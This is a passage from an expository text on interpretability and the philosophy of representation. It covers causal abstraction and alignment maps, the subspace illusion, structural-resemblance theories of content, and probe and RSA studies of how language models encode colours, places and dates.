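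They then turned to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name accordingly. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size.

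These random models can't do the task, so they fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network can. If nothing is swapped, a reversible map followed by its inverse returns the original activation, and the random model still fails. It produces the right names only when the map is used to edit its activations, so the ability to pick the right name must come from the map.

On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tested a less natural algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Every kind of map scored around 50% for this algorithm. They suspect their nonlinear map was too small, while Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty as a sign of how contrived these maps have to be. But for the two more natural algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested on this task, training found nearly perfect maps in every layer.

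### Linear maps or nonlinear ones

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses and encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow arbitrary maps, they can find any algorithm they like in the network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between, and compare the problem to the unresolved argument about how complex a probe should be.

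Without limits, causal abstraction becomes too easy to establish, and Harding's framework has a version of the same problem. If every possible probe counted as a plausible proxy for the later layers, no ablation would succeed. Whatever activation the edit produced, we could define a probe that did well on ordinary activations and also gave a completely confident prediction for that one.

The most common reply is to keep the maps linear. In its favour, Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although some of its features need more than one dimension. Some smaller networks clearly do encode variables nonlinearly. For example, recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector, which researchers call an onion.

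The largest Pythia model provides some evidence for linear maps. It began to learn the names task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the first step, so its score didn't measure what the model had learned. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't support that inclination with an argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that it too was learning part of the task.

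A linear map is therefore no guarantee, but as with probes, a high score is stronger evidence if the same kind of map scores poorly on a model with random weights.

### The subspace illusion

Linear interventions can also mislead for a reason unrelated to the power of the map. Editing part of the activation space can change the model's behaviour in the expected way by activating a parallel pathway, rather than by controlling the feature the researchers had in mind. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) called this an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

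For example, suppose a layer has three numbers. The first and third are both +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, while the second is always 0. Later layers ignore the first number, compute twice the second plus the third, and answer "are" if the total is positive. In normal operation, only the third number affects the answer.

A singular sentence has activation (−1, 0, −1), and a plural one has (1, 0, 1). We replace the singular sentence's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the plural sentence's. This adds (1, 1, 0) and gives (0, 1, −1). The total is now 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the network answers "are". The swap changes the answer even though the network doesn't use this direction to store whether the subject is singular or plural. Later layers ignore the first number in the activation, and the second never varies until we change it. We could detect this by swapping the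 first and second numbers separately, since neither swap alone would change the answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the edits, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causation. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) The reply has some merit, because editing along the direction (1, 1, 0) in the example does control the answer, which is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. But the claim that a network *represents* number along a direction is about what the network does without edits, and the example is a false positive for that claim.

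### Demanding generalisation

In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that, in a minimal sense, every suitable network implements every algorithm, because the maps do provide control over the network in principle. But they deny that every such implementation *explains* what the network does. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just to cover a fixed list of behaviours.

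They illustrate this with a second circuit for the equality task. It computes D₁, which indicates whether the first pair match, and D₂, the final answer, which it computes from all four inputs at once. It never compares the second pair separately, but we can still recover B₂, which is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. The interventions become strange, however, because setting B₁ to 1 requires fixing D₁ at 1 and also rewiring D₂ to compare only the second pair.

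The translation is flawless on the inputs the circuit was built for. But suppose a child who can do the task with shapes and faces then sees arrows pointing up or down. If the child compares each pair separately, we would expect the same comparison to work for arrows. If the child's method is like the second circuit, we have no reason to expect this, because that method has no separate comparison to reuse.

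The Pythia experiments show what such a requirement can rule out. The nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. Ordinary held-out data was therefore not a hard enough test. Testing on new names is better because the proposed algorithm depends only on the order of the names, so a map that has really found it should work with any names.

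There is also some positive evidence. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get altered versions of a task right. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered version gave the price in a different currency.

Of the replies, this one seems the most useful in practice, but a map that generalises gives stronger evidence than one that doesn't. It is hard to believe that a map is only a lookup table if it generalises widely. When a map fails to generalise, the network may still follow the algorithm, because the map may have overfitted to its training examples. Researchers also have to decide how much generalisation to ask for, which will depend on what they want to predict.

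### Letting representation choose the maps

Another reply is to admit only maps whose coordinates correspond to genuine representations. On this view, the lookup-table map fails because the coordinate it labels "B₂" doesn't represent anything about the second pair. The idea fits Jerry Fodor's slogan that there is "no computation without representation", and Geiger and colleagues list it among the options.

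Using interventions to establish representation looks circular if the maps we admit depend on which states represent B₂. We want to show that a state represents B₂ by showing that it plays the role of B₂ in an algorithm the network implements. But whether the network implements the algorithm depends on which maps we admit, so we would have to know which states represent B₂ before we could run the test.

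Whether the circle is vicious depends on what gives an internal state its content. Geiger and colleagues suggest, as many philosophers do, that the state's causal role at least partly determines its content. If causal role alone determined content, the reply would fail, because the unrestricted maps provide a suitable role for every variable of every algorithm.

We can take the contents of the inputs and outputs for granted, but we can't work inwards from them to rule out the contrived maps. Sutter and colleagues hold the inputs and outputs fixed in their theorem, and φ rearranges only what lies between, so all the contrived maps match the sensible ones on both.

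To break the circle, we need an account of content that adds something to causal role. Carrying information is not enough, because a network with random weights already carries all the information in its input. An account based on training history would do better. It would exclude the untrained Pythia models, because nothing in them has acquired a function, though it might still leave many candidate maps for a trained model. An account could also appeal to resemblance. A state might represent the second pair partly because relations among such states mirror relations among the pairs. That would help only if resemblances are harder to find than alignment maps.

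## Resemblance as a theory of representation

Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something partly because it resembles that thing. In the equality task, causal role gave no reason to say that a state represents the second pair of objects rather than whatever a contrived map assigns to it. Resemblance might give such a reason, but only if resemblances are hard to find. The kind that most theorists have in mind is very easy to find unless they add further conditions.

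### From shared properties to shared structure

In the simplest version of the theory, one thing represents another by sharing a property with it, as a red patch on a paint chart represents red paint. Brains and neural networks can't represent things this way in general. A person can think of a red tomato without any part of their brain turning red, and a network's activations are lists of numbers, which can't be red, plural or north of anything.

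Most current theories therefore appeal to shared relations. On a 1:20,000 street map of Toronto, two points lie less than 5 cm apart exactly when the places they stand for lie less than 1 km apart. Shea (2018), in *Structural Correspondence*, defines this kind of mirroring precisely. Let V be a relation among some vehicles and H a relation among some things in the world. The two relations correspond if some function f assigns one of the things to each vehicle, leaves none of the things out, and satisfies

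V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ. The double arrow means "exactly when". In the Toronto example, f takes each printed point to a place, V is "less than 5 cm apart" and H is "less than 1 km apart". The definition allows two vehicles to stand for the same thing. If no two do, f is an isomorphism, and the two structures have exactly the same form.

On a street map, V and H are both distances, but they can also be quite different kinds of relation. Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate each other, so co-activation among cells mirrors nearness among locations, even though the layout of the cells in the brain doesn't match the layout of the locations.

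When the rat rests, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes it is about to take. Current evidence suggests that rats plan their routes this way. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat runs through several sequences leading to food and follows the shortest. If so, the rat uses co-activation as a proxy for distance, much as a person might measure a route on a map before walking it. The rat could also learn to press a lever whenever one cell fires, but then it would be using that cell as a detector, and the relations among the cells would not matter.

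### What the defenders add

Defenders of the theory emphasise different parts of it. Chris Swoyer thought the main benefit of a structural correspondence was "surrogative reasoning", such as measuring a map to draw a conclusion about the streets. Robert Cummins distinguished what a structure represents, which he thought depended only on its form, from its target, the thing a system applies it to. Someone who uses a map of Toronto to get around Ottawa goes wrong because what the map represents doesn't fit the target. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie required the relations among the vehicles to be physical, and applied the theory to neural networks.

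Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, describe structural similarity as a "fuel of success". They mean that making a vehicle resemble its target less would tend to cause the system relying on it to do worse. They also argue that such vehicles differ from mere detectors. Shea thinks that a correspondence helps to fix content only when it explains how a system manages to do what evolution or learning has shaped it to do.

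### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1960s that resemblance has the wrong logical form to explain representation. Resemblance is symmetric. If a portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles him, he resembles it just as much, but he doesn't represent it. Resemblance is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself perfectly, but hardly anything represents itself.

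Both points carry over to structural correspondence. If f is an isomorphism from points to places, its inverse is an isomorphism from places to points, and everything corresponds to itself under the identity function. Allowing two vehicles to stand for one thing makes the relation asymmetric in some cases, but the asymmetry can run in the wrong direction. Suppose each printed dot covers forty buildings. We can assign a dot to every building, but assigning one building to each dot leaves most of the buildings out. By the definition, the buildings could then correspond to the dots, but not vice versa.

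The usual reply is that use gives the relation its direction. People normally use a map to find their way around Toronto. In the rare cases where they use the streets to find out what is on the map, perhaps to restore a damaged copy, the streets stand in for the map. O'Brien similarly argues that representation is a relation among three things, and that treating it as a relation between two has misled philosophers about content.

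The reply answers Goodman, but it changes the theory so that resemblance alone is no longer enough to make something a representation. Defenders now need to explain use without assuming an interpreter who already understands the vehicle.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more damaging problem. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure you like, so Russell's claim would leave us knowing little more than how many things there are. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces the worry that correspondences are too easy to find at least as far back as Newman's paper.

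We can prove the point for four items by adapting an example of Shea's. Four macaques, A, B, C and D, form a strict hierarchy, ranked in that order from top to bottom. We assign any four objects, say a key, a shoe, a coin and a spoon, to A, B, C and D in that order, and define a relation V that holds between two objects exactly when the first one's macaque outranks the second one's. V then holds for (key, shoe), (key, coin), (key, spoon), (shoe, coin), (shoe, spoon) and (coin, spoon). The formula for structural correspondence is true of every pair because we defined V to make it true.

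The proof works for any structure on four things, not only a hierarchy, and for any four objects. Four things form 16 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of pairs, and we can copy any of them onto the objects in the same way. If correspondence were enough for representation, any four objects in a kitchen drawer would represent the macaques and every other group of four.

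The construction relies on what Shea calls a thin notion of a relation, under which any set of ordered pairs counts as one. To rule out such constructions in this example, we have to admit only relations that we can specify without mentioning the macaques, such as "heavier than", and also fix in advance which object we assign to which macaque. If we don't fix the assignment and the four objects differ in weight, we can assign the heaviest to A, the next heaviest to B and so on, and "heavier than" will correspond to "outranks". With the assignment fixed, only one of the 24 possible orders of weight matches the hierarchy. With ten objects, it is one in about 3.6 million.

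Place cells meet both requirements. The location where a cell fires determines which place it corresponds to, and neuroscientists can measure co-activation separately. A language model's activations for city names are a less clear case. The prompt determines which activation corresponds to which city, but a researcher who fits a probe also chooses the relation, because fitting selects the direction along which the activations are compared. A linear probe can fit any labels when there are few enough inputs, so it could order a few thousand cities by longitude or, just as easily, alphabetically by their mayors' surnames. Such a correspondence is informative only if it also holds for cities that were not used to fit the probe.

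Shea requires the system to be sensitive to V, so that whether V holds between two vehicles affects later processing and eventually behaviour. This requirement blocks Newman's construction in most cases, because very few of the 65,536 relations on four states will have such an effect. Shea doesn't restrict the theory to "natural" relations, because he thinks that would exclude too much.

### A map made by accident

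If spilled ink happened to form a perfect street map of London, would the stain represent London? In this case we wouldn't have to invent any strange relations, since the distances on the paper really would match the distances in the city.

Some people think this isn't worth arguing about. In a clear case of representation, they say, a map has many features that match London's, it has them because of a process that tends to produce such matches, and it helps people get around. The stain also matches London and helps people get around, but no such process produced it, so it is a borderline case of representation, as a virus is a borderline case of life. People who disagree about whether the stain represents London agree about how it came about and what we could do with it. They only use the word "represents" differently, and could settle the matter by using two words.

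The opposing view is that the stain clearly isn't a representation, rather than being a borderline case. A cloud that looks like a face does not represent anyone, and random letters that happen to spell a name don't refer to the person who has it. Borderline cases arise when a word applies to some degree, as "sport" does to chess. The stain is more like Edmund Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, in which someone has a justified true belief that plainly isn't knowledge. Such examples show that a definition has left something out. On this view, resemblance isn't necessary either, since a pebble can stand in for a missing chess piece.

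The first side is right that nothing about the stain itself depends on the answer, but how a resemblance came about matters to anyone who has checked only part of it. If the first fifty streets on a map are correct, we have good reason to trust the rest if a surveyor drew it, but almost no reason to trust the fifty-first if the map is a stain. Researchers who find a correspondence between activations and cities face the same question about the network, whatever we decide to call the result. Whether they should expect the correspondence to extend to new cities depends on whether training produced it or they came across it by searching through many possible relations.

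### Exploiting a correspondence

The standard fix for all three problems is to require exploitation, meaning that the system must succeed at some task because it uses the correspondence. This requirement gives the relation a direction and excludes most of Newman's relations. It also means that the stain has no content while nobody uses it to navigate.

Shea shows how a system can use its vehicles without using the relations among them. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that corresponds to "higher than". The monkeys respond appropriately to each call because it correlates with a particular predator. But they never compare one call with another, so the relation among the calls plays no part in their success. According to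 Shea, that relation doesn't represent height or anything else.

The philosopher Matej Kohár has argued that exploitation makes resemblance redundant, because the structure of the vehicle already explains the system's success. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, answer that similarity is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on the vehicle alone. They seem to be right, at least about success. The lines on an old map explain why a driver turned left, but not why the turn led to the station in 1990 and leads to a building site now, because the city has changed and the map hasn't.

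More resemblance does not always mean more success, though. Mamak and Miłkowski point out that a vehicle that copied its target in full would be too complex to use, and might fit accidental details that don't help with prediction. The London Underground map distorts distances badly, but passengers find it easier to use than an accurate one. Its success depends on getting the order of the stations and the connections between lines right. So to test for exploitation, researchers need to name the relation that is supposed to matter and change that one.

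### Two tests for language models

Williams divides exploitation into two parts and asks whether language models satisfy each. The first part is causal sensitivity, which requires that processing in the model depend on the relation among its internal states. Williams borrows an example from Shea to show why. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to mirror some relation among things in a person's surroundings. The shades wouldn't represent that relation, because processing in the brain is very unlikely to depend on whether one neuron is darker than another.

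This test is more specific than the interventions used to show that a model relies on a direction. If changing one activation changes the model's answer, that shows the activation matters, but not that the model responds to how it is related to other activations. The relation also has to be one that researchers can describe in advance, such as distance or a fixed offset, because an unrestricted alignment map can pass causal tests too.

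Williams's best evidence comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who studied how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" after seeing an example about France and Paris. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activation that changed the answer it would have given from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, the answer changed from "China" to "Beijing" in one case and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu" in another. The intervention often raised the right city in the model's ranking without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

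This suggests that the offset between a country and its capital plays a role in the model's processing. Williams also supposes, while admitting that this is speculation, that the model computes the offset between "France" and "Paris" and then applies it to "Poland". Without that computation, the case looks more like that of the vervets, because a model that adds a stored vector to whichever country it is processing handles one activation at a time and need not compare any two.

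The second part of exploitation, success relevance, requires that how well the system does depend on how closely its internal structure corresponds to the external one. Williams imagines that distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances between patterns, so the case could meet the first requirement. But if the asteroids moved and the match disappeared, the frog would catch as many flies as before.

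To apply this test to a language model, we have to say what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about which word people were most likely to write next. Williams defines success by how the model was trained. A model trained only to predict text has the task of producing probable words. If developers train it further on human ratings of its answers, it may also have the task of giving true answers, because raters penalise answers for being false.

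The task of predicting text doesn't determine which correspondence the model uses. The model could rely on real geography as an intermediate step, even when imitating someone who is bad at geography. It could also rely only on which words tend to occur together, in which case its activations would resemble the world merely because the statistics of language do. The same doubt applies to other measured correspondences, such as the one between activations for colour words and the colours themselves.

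Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish the two possibilities. It requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers would adjust the activations to match either the true capitals or the common word pairs more closely, then see which change improved the model's performance more.

Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They used a probe to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for cities towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped a little. Williams thinks the researchers should have asked how probable the answers were, not whether they were true, because both models had learned only to predict text. Williams also notes that they didn't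 test the rival correspondence with word statistics. The result makes it more likely that the models exploit a correspondence with geography, but an edit that damages the geographical structure may damage the statistical one too.

### Whether an activation space can be a representation

A further objection is that activations are the wrong sort of thing to be structural representations, even if a correspondence exists. It begins from an analysis by Gładziejewski that many defenders accept. As Mamak and Miłkowski summarise it, a vehicle is a structural representation of a target if four conditions hold:

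1. The vehicle is structurally similar to the target.
2. The similarity lets the vehicle guide the system's actions towards the target.
3. The vehicle can do this when it is decoupled from the target, as when someone plans a trip to Toronto from a desk in Lisbon.
4. The system can detect when the vehicle has misled it.

The objection concerns the first condition. A printed map is a single object whose parts all exist at once. An activation space is the set of all the activations that a layer could produce, and the layer produces them one at a time. When a model processes "Paris" on Monday and "Rome" on Tuesday, no object contains both activations as parts. The set of activations may mirror the map of Europe, but a set is an abstraction and can't cause anything inside a mechanism. Critics who developed this argument for brains conclude that the set that resembles the world is not a vehicle.

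Shea's definition could avoid the problem, because it treats a structural representation as a *collection* of representations in which relations among the vehicles represent relations among things. Critics reply that this gives up the theory's main attraction, the promise of finding a concrete part of the mechanism that works because of what it resembles. But they allow that resemblance might still play a smaller role. The position of the "Paris" activation among all the possible ones might help determine what that activation represents, even if the space as a whole represents nothing.

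The objection also has less force against language models than against brains. When a transformer processes the sentence "Rome is south of Paris", it holds activations for both cities at the same time and in the same layer, but at different positions in the text. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions, takes two activations as input, and Williams suggests that it plays some part in any comparison between them. So when cities appear together in a prompt, there can be a concrete structure whose parts coexist and whose relations the model could use. When a prompt mentions only Paris, the rest of the map exists only in the sense that the same weights would produce other activations if the prompt named other cities.

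## Comparing the geometry of activations with the world

Researchers can run a language model on one city after another, record the activations, and measure how closely their arrangement matches that of the real cities. They use separate runs because a model given a prompt that mentions only Paris holds no activation for Rome. They have found such matches for colours, places and dates. It is less clear whether the activations reflect the world itself or only patterns in text, which in turn reflect the world.

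### Representational similarity analysis

A linear probe can compare activations with the world, but only after someone has fitted its weights. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method common in neuroscience, compares distances instead and needs no fitting. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, note that this lets researchers compare very different systems, such as brain scans and the units of an artificial network. To compare activations with an outside domain, they would:

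1. Choose a set of items and record the activation for each.
2. Calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of items.
3. Make a second table with the distance between the same two items in the outside domain.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.

Suppose a model produces the two-number activations (0, 0) for "red", (3, 0) for "orange" and (3, 4) for "blue". The distances between the colours themselves are made up, but their order is realistic.

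| Pair | Distance between activations | Distance between colours |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 3 | 60 |
| red, blue | 5 | 180 |
| orange, blue | 4 | 210 |

The average distance is 4 for the activations and 150 for the colours. Subtracting these averages from the distances leaves (−1, 1, 0) for the activations and (−90, 30, 60) for the colours. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 90 + 30 + 0 = 120. Dividing this by √2 × √12,600, the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.76.

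Some researchers prefer Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the distances. The table's rows form three pairs. In two of them, the row with the longer activation distance also has the longer colour distance. In the third, it has the shorter one. Tau is therefore (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Three items are far too few for a real test. If we shuffled the colour names at random, the two orders would match perfectly one time in six. Eighteen colours give 153 pairs, which makes a high correlation much harder to get by luck.

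RSA measures the degree of structural correspondence by comparing distances between activations with distances between the things they represent. Unlike a probe, it can't ignore directions that are irrelevant to the question. A model could store exact colour coordinates in three directions out of 768 and still get a low score, because the other directions reflect unrelated facts, such as "orange" also being a fruit. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that a structure is missing.

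### Colour words

The best-known study of colour is *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* by Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021). They used coloured chips to place 18 one-word colour terms in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look. They then compared these positions with activations from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models trained only on text, using RSA and a linear map fitted from one space to the other. They found a correspondence with both methods, which Williams describes as modest but statistically significant.

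Since the models had never received an image, this result seemed to show that text alone can teach a network something about how colours look. But Abdou and colleagues also tested much simpler summaries of text, and these aligned with the colour space too. One used pointwise mutual information, which for two words i and j is

PMI(i, j) = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

Here P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of finding each word at all. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 2 means the words occur together four times as often as they would if they were independent. A table of PMI values contains no model of vision. If it resembles the colour space, a language model's activations could resemble the colour space just because they reflect the table.

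The colours mentioned in text sometimes differ from the colours of real objects, partly because people tend not to mention what is obvious. According to a summary in RWS's *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models*, Paik and colleagues (2021) tested 14 models on the colours of objects. On average, the models' answers correlated better with the colours mentioned in text than with people's judgments of the objects. This suggests that where the two differed, the answers of models of that generation reflected the text.

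### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world. They ran 39,585 place names through the Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures, and applied it to several smaller-scale datasets.

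Each probe's score was its R², which is 1 minus the ratio of its summed squared errors to the summed squared distances of the true values from their average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, probes scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did little better on places around the world.

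Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a way for a probe to get a high score without any map in the model. Suppose the model has a separate direction u_c for each country c, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and that the activation for a French place contains u_France and no other country's direction. Fitting could produce the probe

w = latitude(France) u_France + latitude(Kenya) u_Kenya + …

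If the model's activations h encoded only which country each place is in, the probe's output w·h would be the latitude of France for every place in France. All of the geography would be in the probe, which learned it from the labels.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had not seen the country. The probes tended to place held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, since features for larger regions could also have helped the probes place those countries.

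They also looked for evidence that the model uses this information. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous example of each. This shows that the neuron affects answers about dates, but three examples can't show that the model uses a timeline.

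More recent work makes similar claims about relations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model combines spatial relations through consistent geometric operations in a low-dimensional subspace, though it covers only a few relations and no moving objects. The capital-city experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) had already shown that models can depend on such an operation, since adding one fixed vector often turned a country into its capital. Williams notes that the interventions failed less often for other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. Each task has its own vector, but if models also handle verbs by adding one, the operation looks more like a general way of relating words than something specific to geography.

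### How much simple word vectors can do

If the geographic information in activations comes from word statistics, simpler representations built from those statistics should contain much of the same information. Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models* by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word vectors. A static vector summarises which words a given word tends to appear with, and it is the same in every sentence. For names with several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors.

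He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which give places that share a name separate vectors. These are static too, but the user has to supply the right article, whereas a language model must identify the place from its name. The scores below are for names that have such a vector.

| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
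| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on dates. A fixed record of word associations can therefore reach an R² of about 0.8, so that score can't show that a network has built a map or a timeline.

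Llama-2's median error is 758 km, less than a third of the median error for the article vectors. R² understates this difference because most of the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries. According to Barenholtz, assigning each place the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 to 0.97. That is higher than the score of any of the language models, even though this method gives Marseille and Calais the same position.

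A map should also put places in the right order within a country. None of the probes did this well. Llama-2's predictions had a within-country correlation of 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for the GloVe vectors. But an ordinary probe's score depends little on such details, because sorting places by country is enough to get most of the available score. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what GloVe could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2's activations contain some local geography that simple word vectors don't account for, though whether richer word associations could is an open question.

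Every method failed when a whole continent was left out of the probes' training data. R² fell below zero, meaning the probes did worse than always guessing the average. Barenholtz considers such tests a good way to distinguish a map from word associations. But failing them doesn't rule out a map, because the model may encode position in a form that a linear probe can read only near the places the probe was trained on.

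### Why word statistics have the shape of the world

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains earlier findings that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. It attributes both to a symmetry in text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so May and July are related in much the same way as October and December.

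We can see why this produces a circle by using seasons instead of months. Suppose the association of a season with itself is 1, with a neighbouring season 0.5, and with the opposite season 0.25. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Summer** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Autumn** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
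| **Winter** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Word-embedding methods roughly keep the strongest patterns in such a table, which are its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled, by its eigenvalue, when we multiply the table by it. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.75, 0, −0.75, 0), so the eigenvalue is 0.75. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.25. The remaining eigenvector assigns every season the same number, so it disappears when we subtract the average.

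If we use the two strongest patterns as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), up to a common scale. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, and we computed this only from how often the words occur together. With more items, the coordinates become sine and cosine waves. Karkada and colleagues derive these waves for months and years and find that the waves closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

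They extend the theory to places, whose names also occur together more or less often depending on how far apart the places are. A weighted sum of waves can approximate latitude or longitude well over the range it was fitted on, which would explain why linear probes work. Outside that range, the waves oscillate while the true coordinate keeps rising, so a probe trained without the Americas might badly misplace them even if the model's layout of places is orderly.

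Karkada and colleagues then deleted every sentence that mentioned two months and trained embeddings on the remaining text. The circle still appeared when the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season. "Snow" and "skiing", for instance, would still connect December with January even if no sentence contained both months.

This result supports the word-statistics reading, but it also weakens the contrast between representing word statistics and representing the world. The words have these patterns because the calendar itself is cyclical, so if a network captures the patterns, its resemblance to the calendar is no accident. The network learns about the calendar indirectly, through text, and we would expect its representation to be accurate where the text is accurate and to repeat the text's mistakes.

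Li, Viégas and Wattenberg draw a more limited conclusion, because they don't count a world model as *learned* if an equally simple function can read it from the input. They note that co-occurrence tables already contain a rough linear model of geography and other subjects, and conclude that more work is needed to show that the map in Llama-2 is learned. It's not obvious how to apply this standard to a language model, because its input is a single prompt and not a table of statistics for a whole corpus. The network had to extract those statistics during training, which is an achievement, though a smaller one than working out where places are.

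### Models that resemble each other

Some researchers compare models with one another instead of with the world. Huh and colleagues (2024) observed that as models get larger and better, the relations among their activations become more alike, even when one model processes images and another text. They suggested that this happens because all the models are approximating the same underlying reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

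Models of the same kind could also develop similar representations because they were trained on similar data. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so they would share its distortions as well as its facts. Agreement between image models and text models is harder to explain this way, though people chose both what to photograph and what to write about.

Landau and Keren object that alignment between two models doesn't establish what either represents. Two systems can sort their inputs the same way even though a given internal state correlates with many different things in the world. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a version of this the disjunction problem.) Landau and Keren distinguish a modest form of the hypothesis, that models converge on similar statistical models of whatever produced their data, from the stronger claim that models recover the structure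 of reality. The evidence fits the modest form just as well.

There is a technical problem too, because some measures of similarity rise with the size of the models. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For n inputs, put one model's activations in the rows of a table X and the other's in the rows of Y, and subtract the average from every column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. We get the same result by making a table of the similarities between inputs for each model and comparing the two tables.

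Suppose both models produce only noise, with p independent random numbers of variance 1 for every input. The similarity of an input to itself is then about p in both models. The similarity of two different inputs averages 0, with a typical size of √p. When we compare the tables, the n self-similarities agree and contribute about np² to the numerator. The other products cancel out there, but their squares add about n²p to the denominator. So

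CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n).

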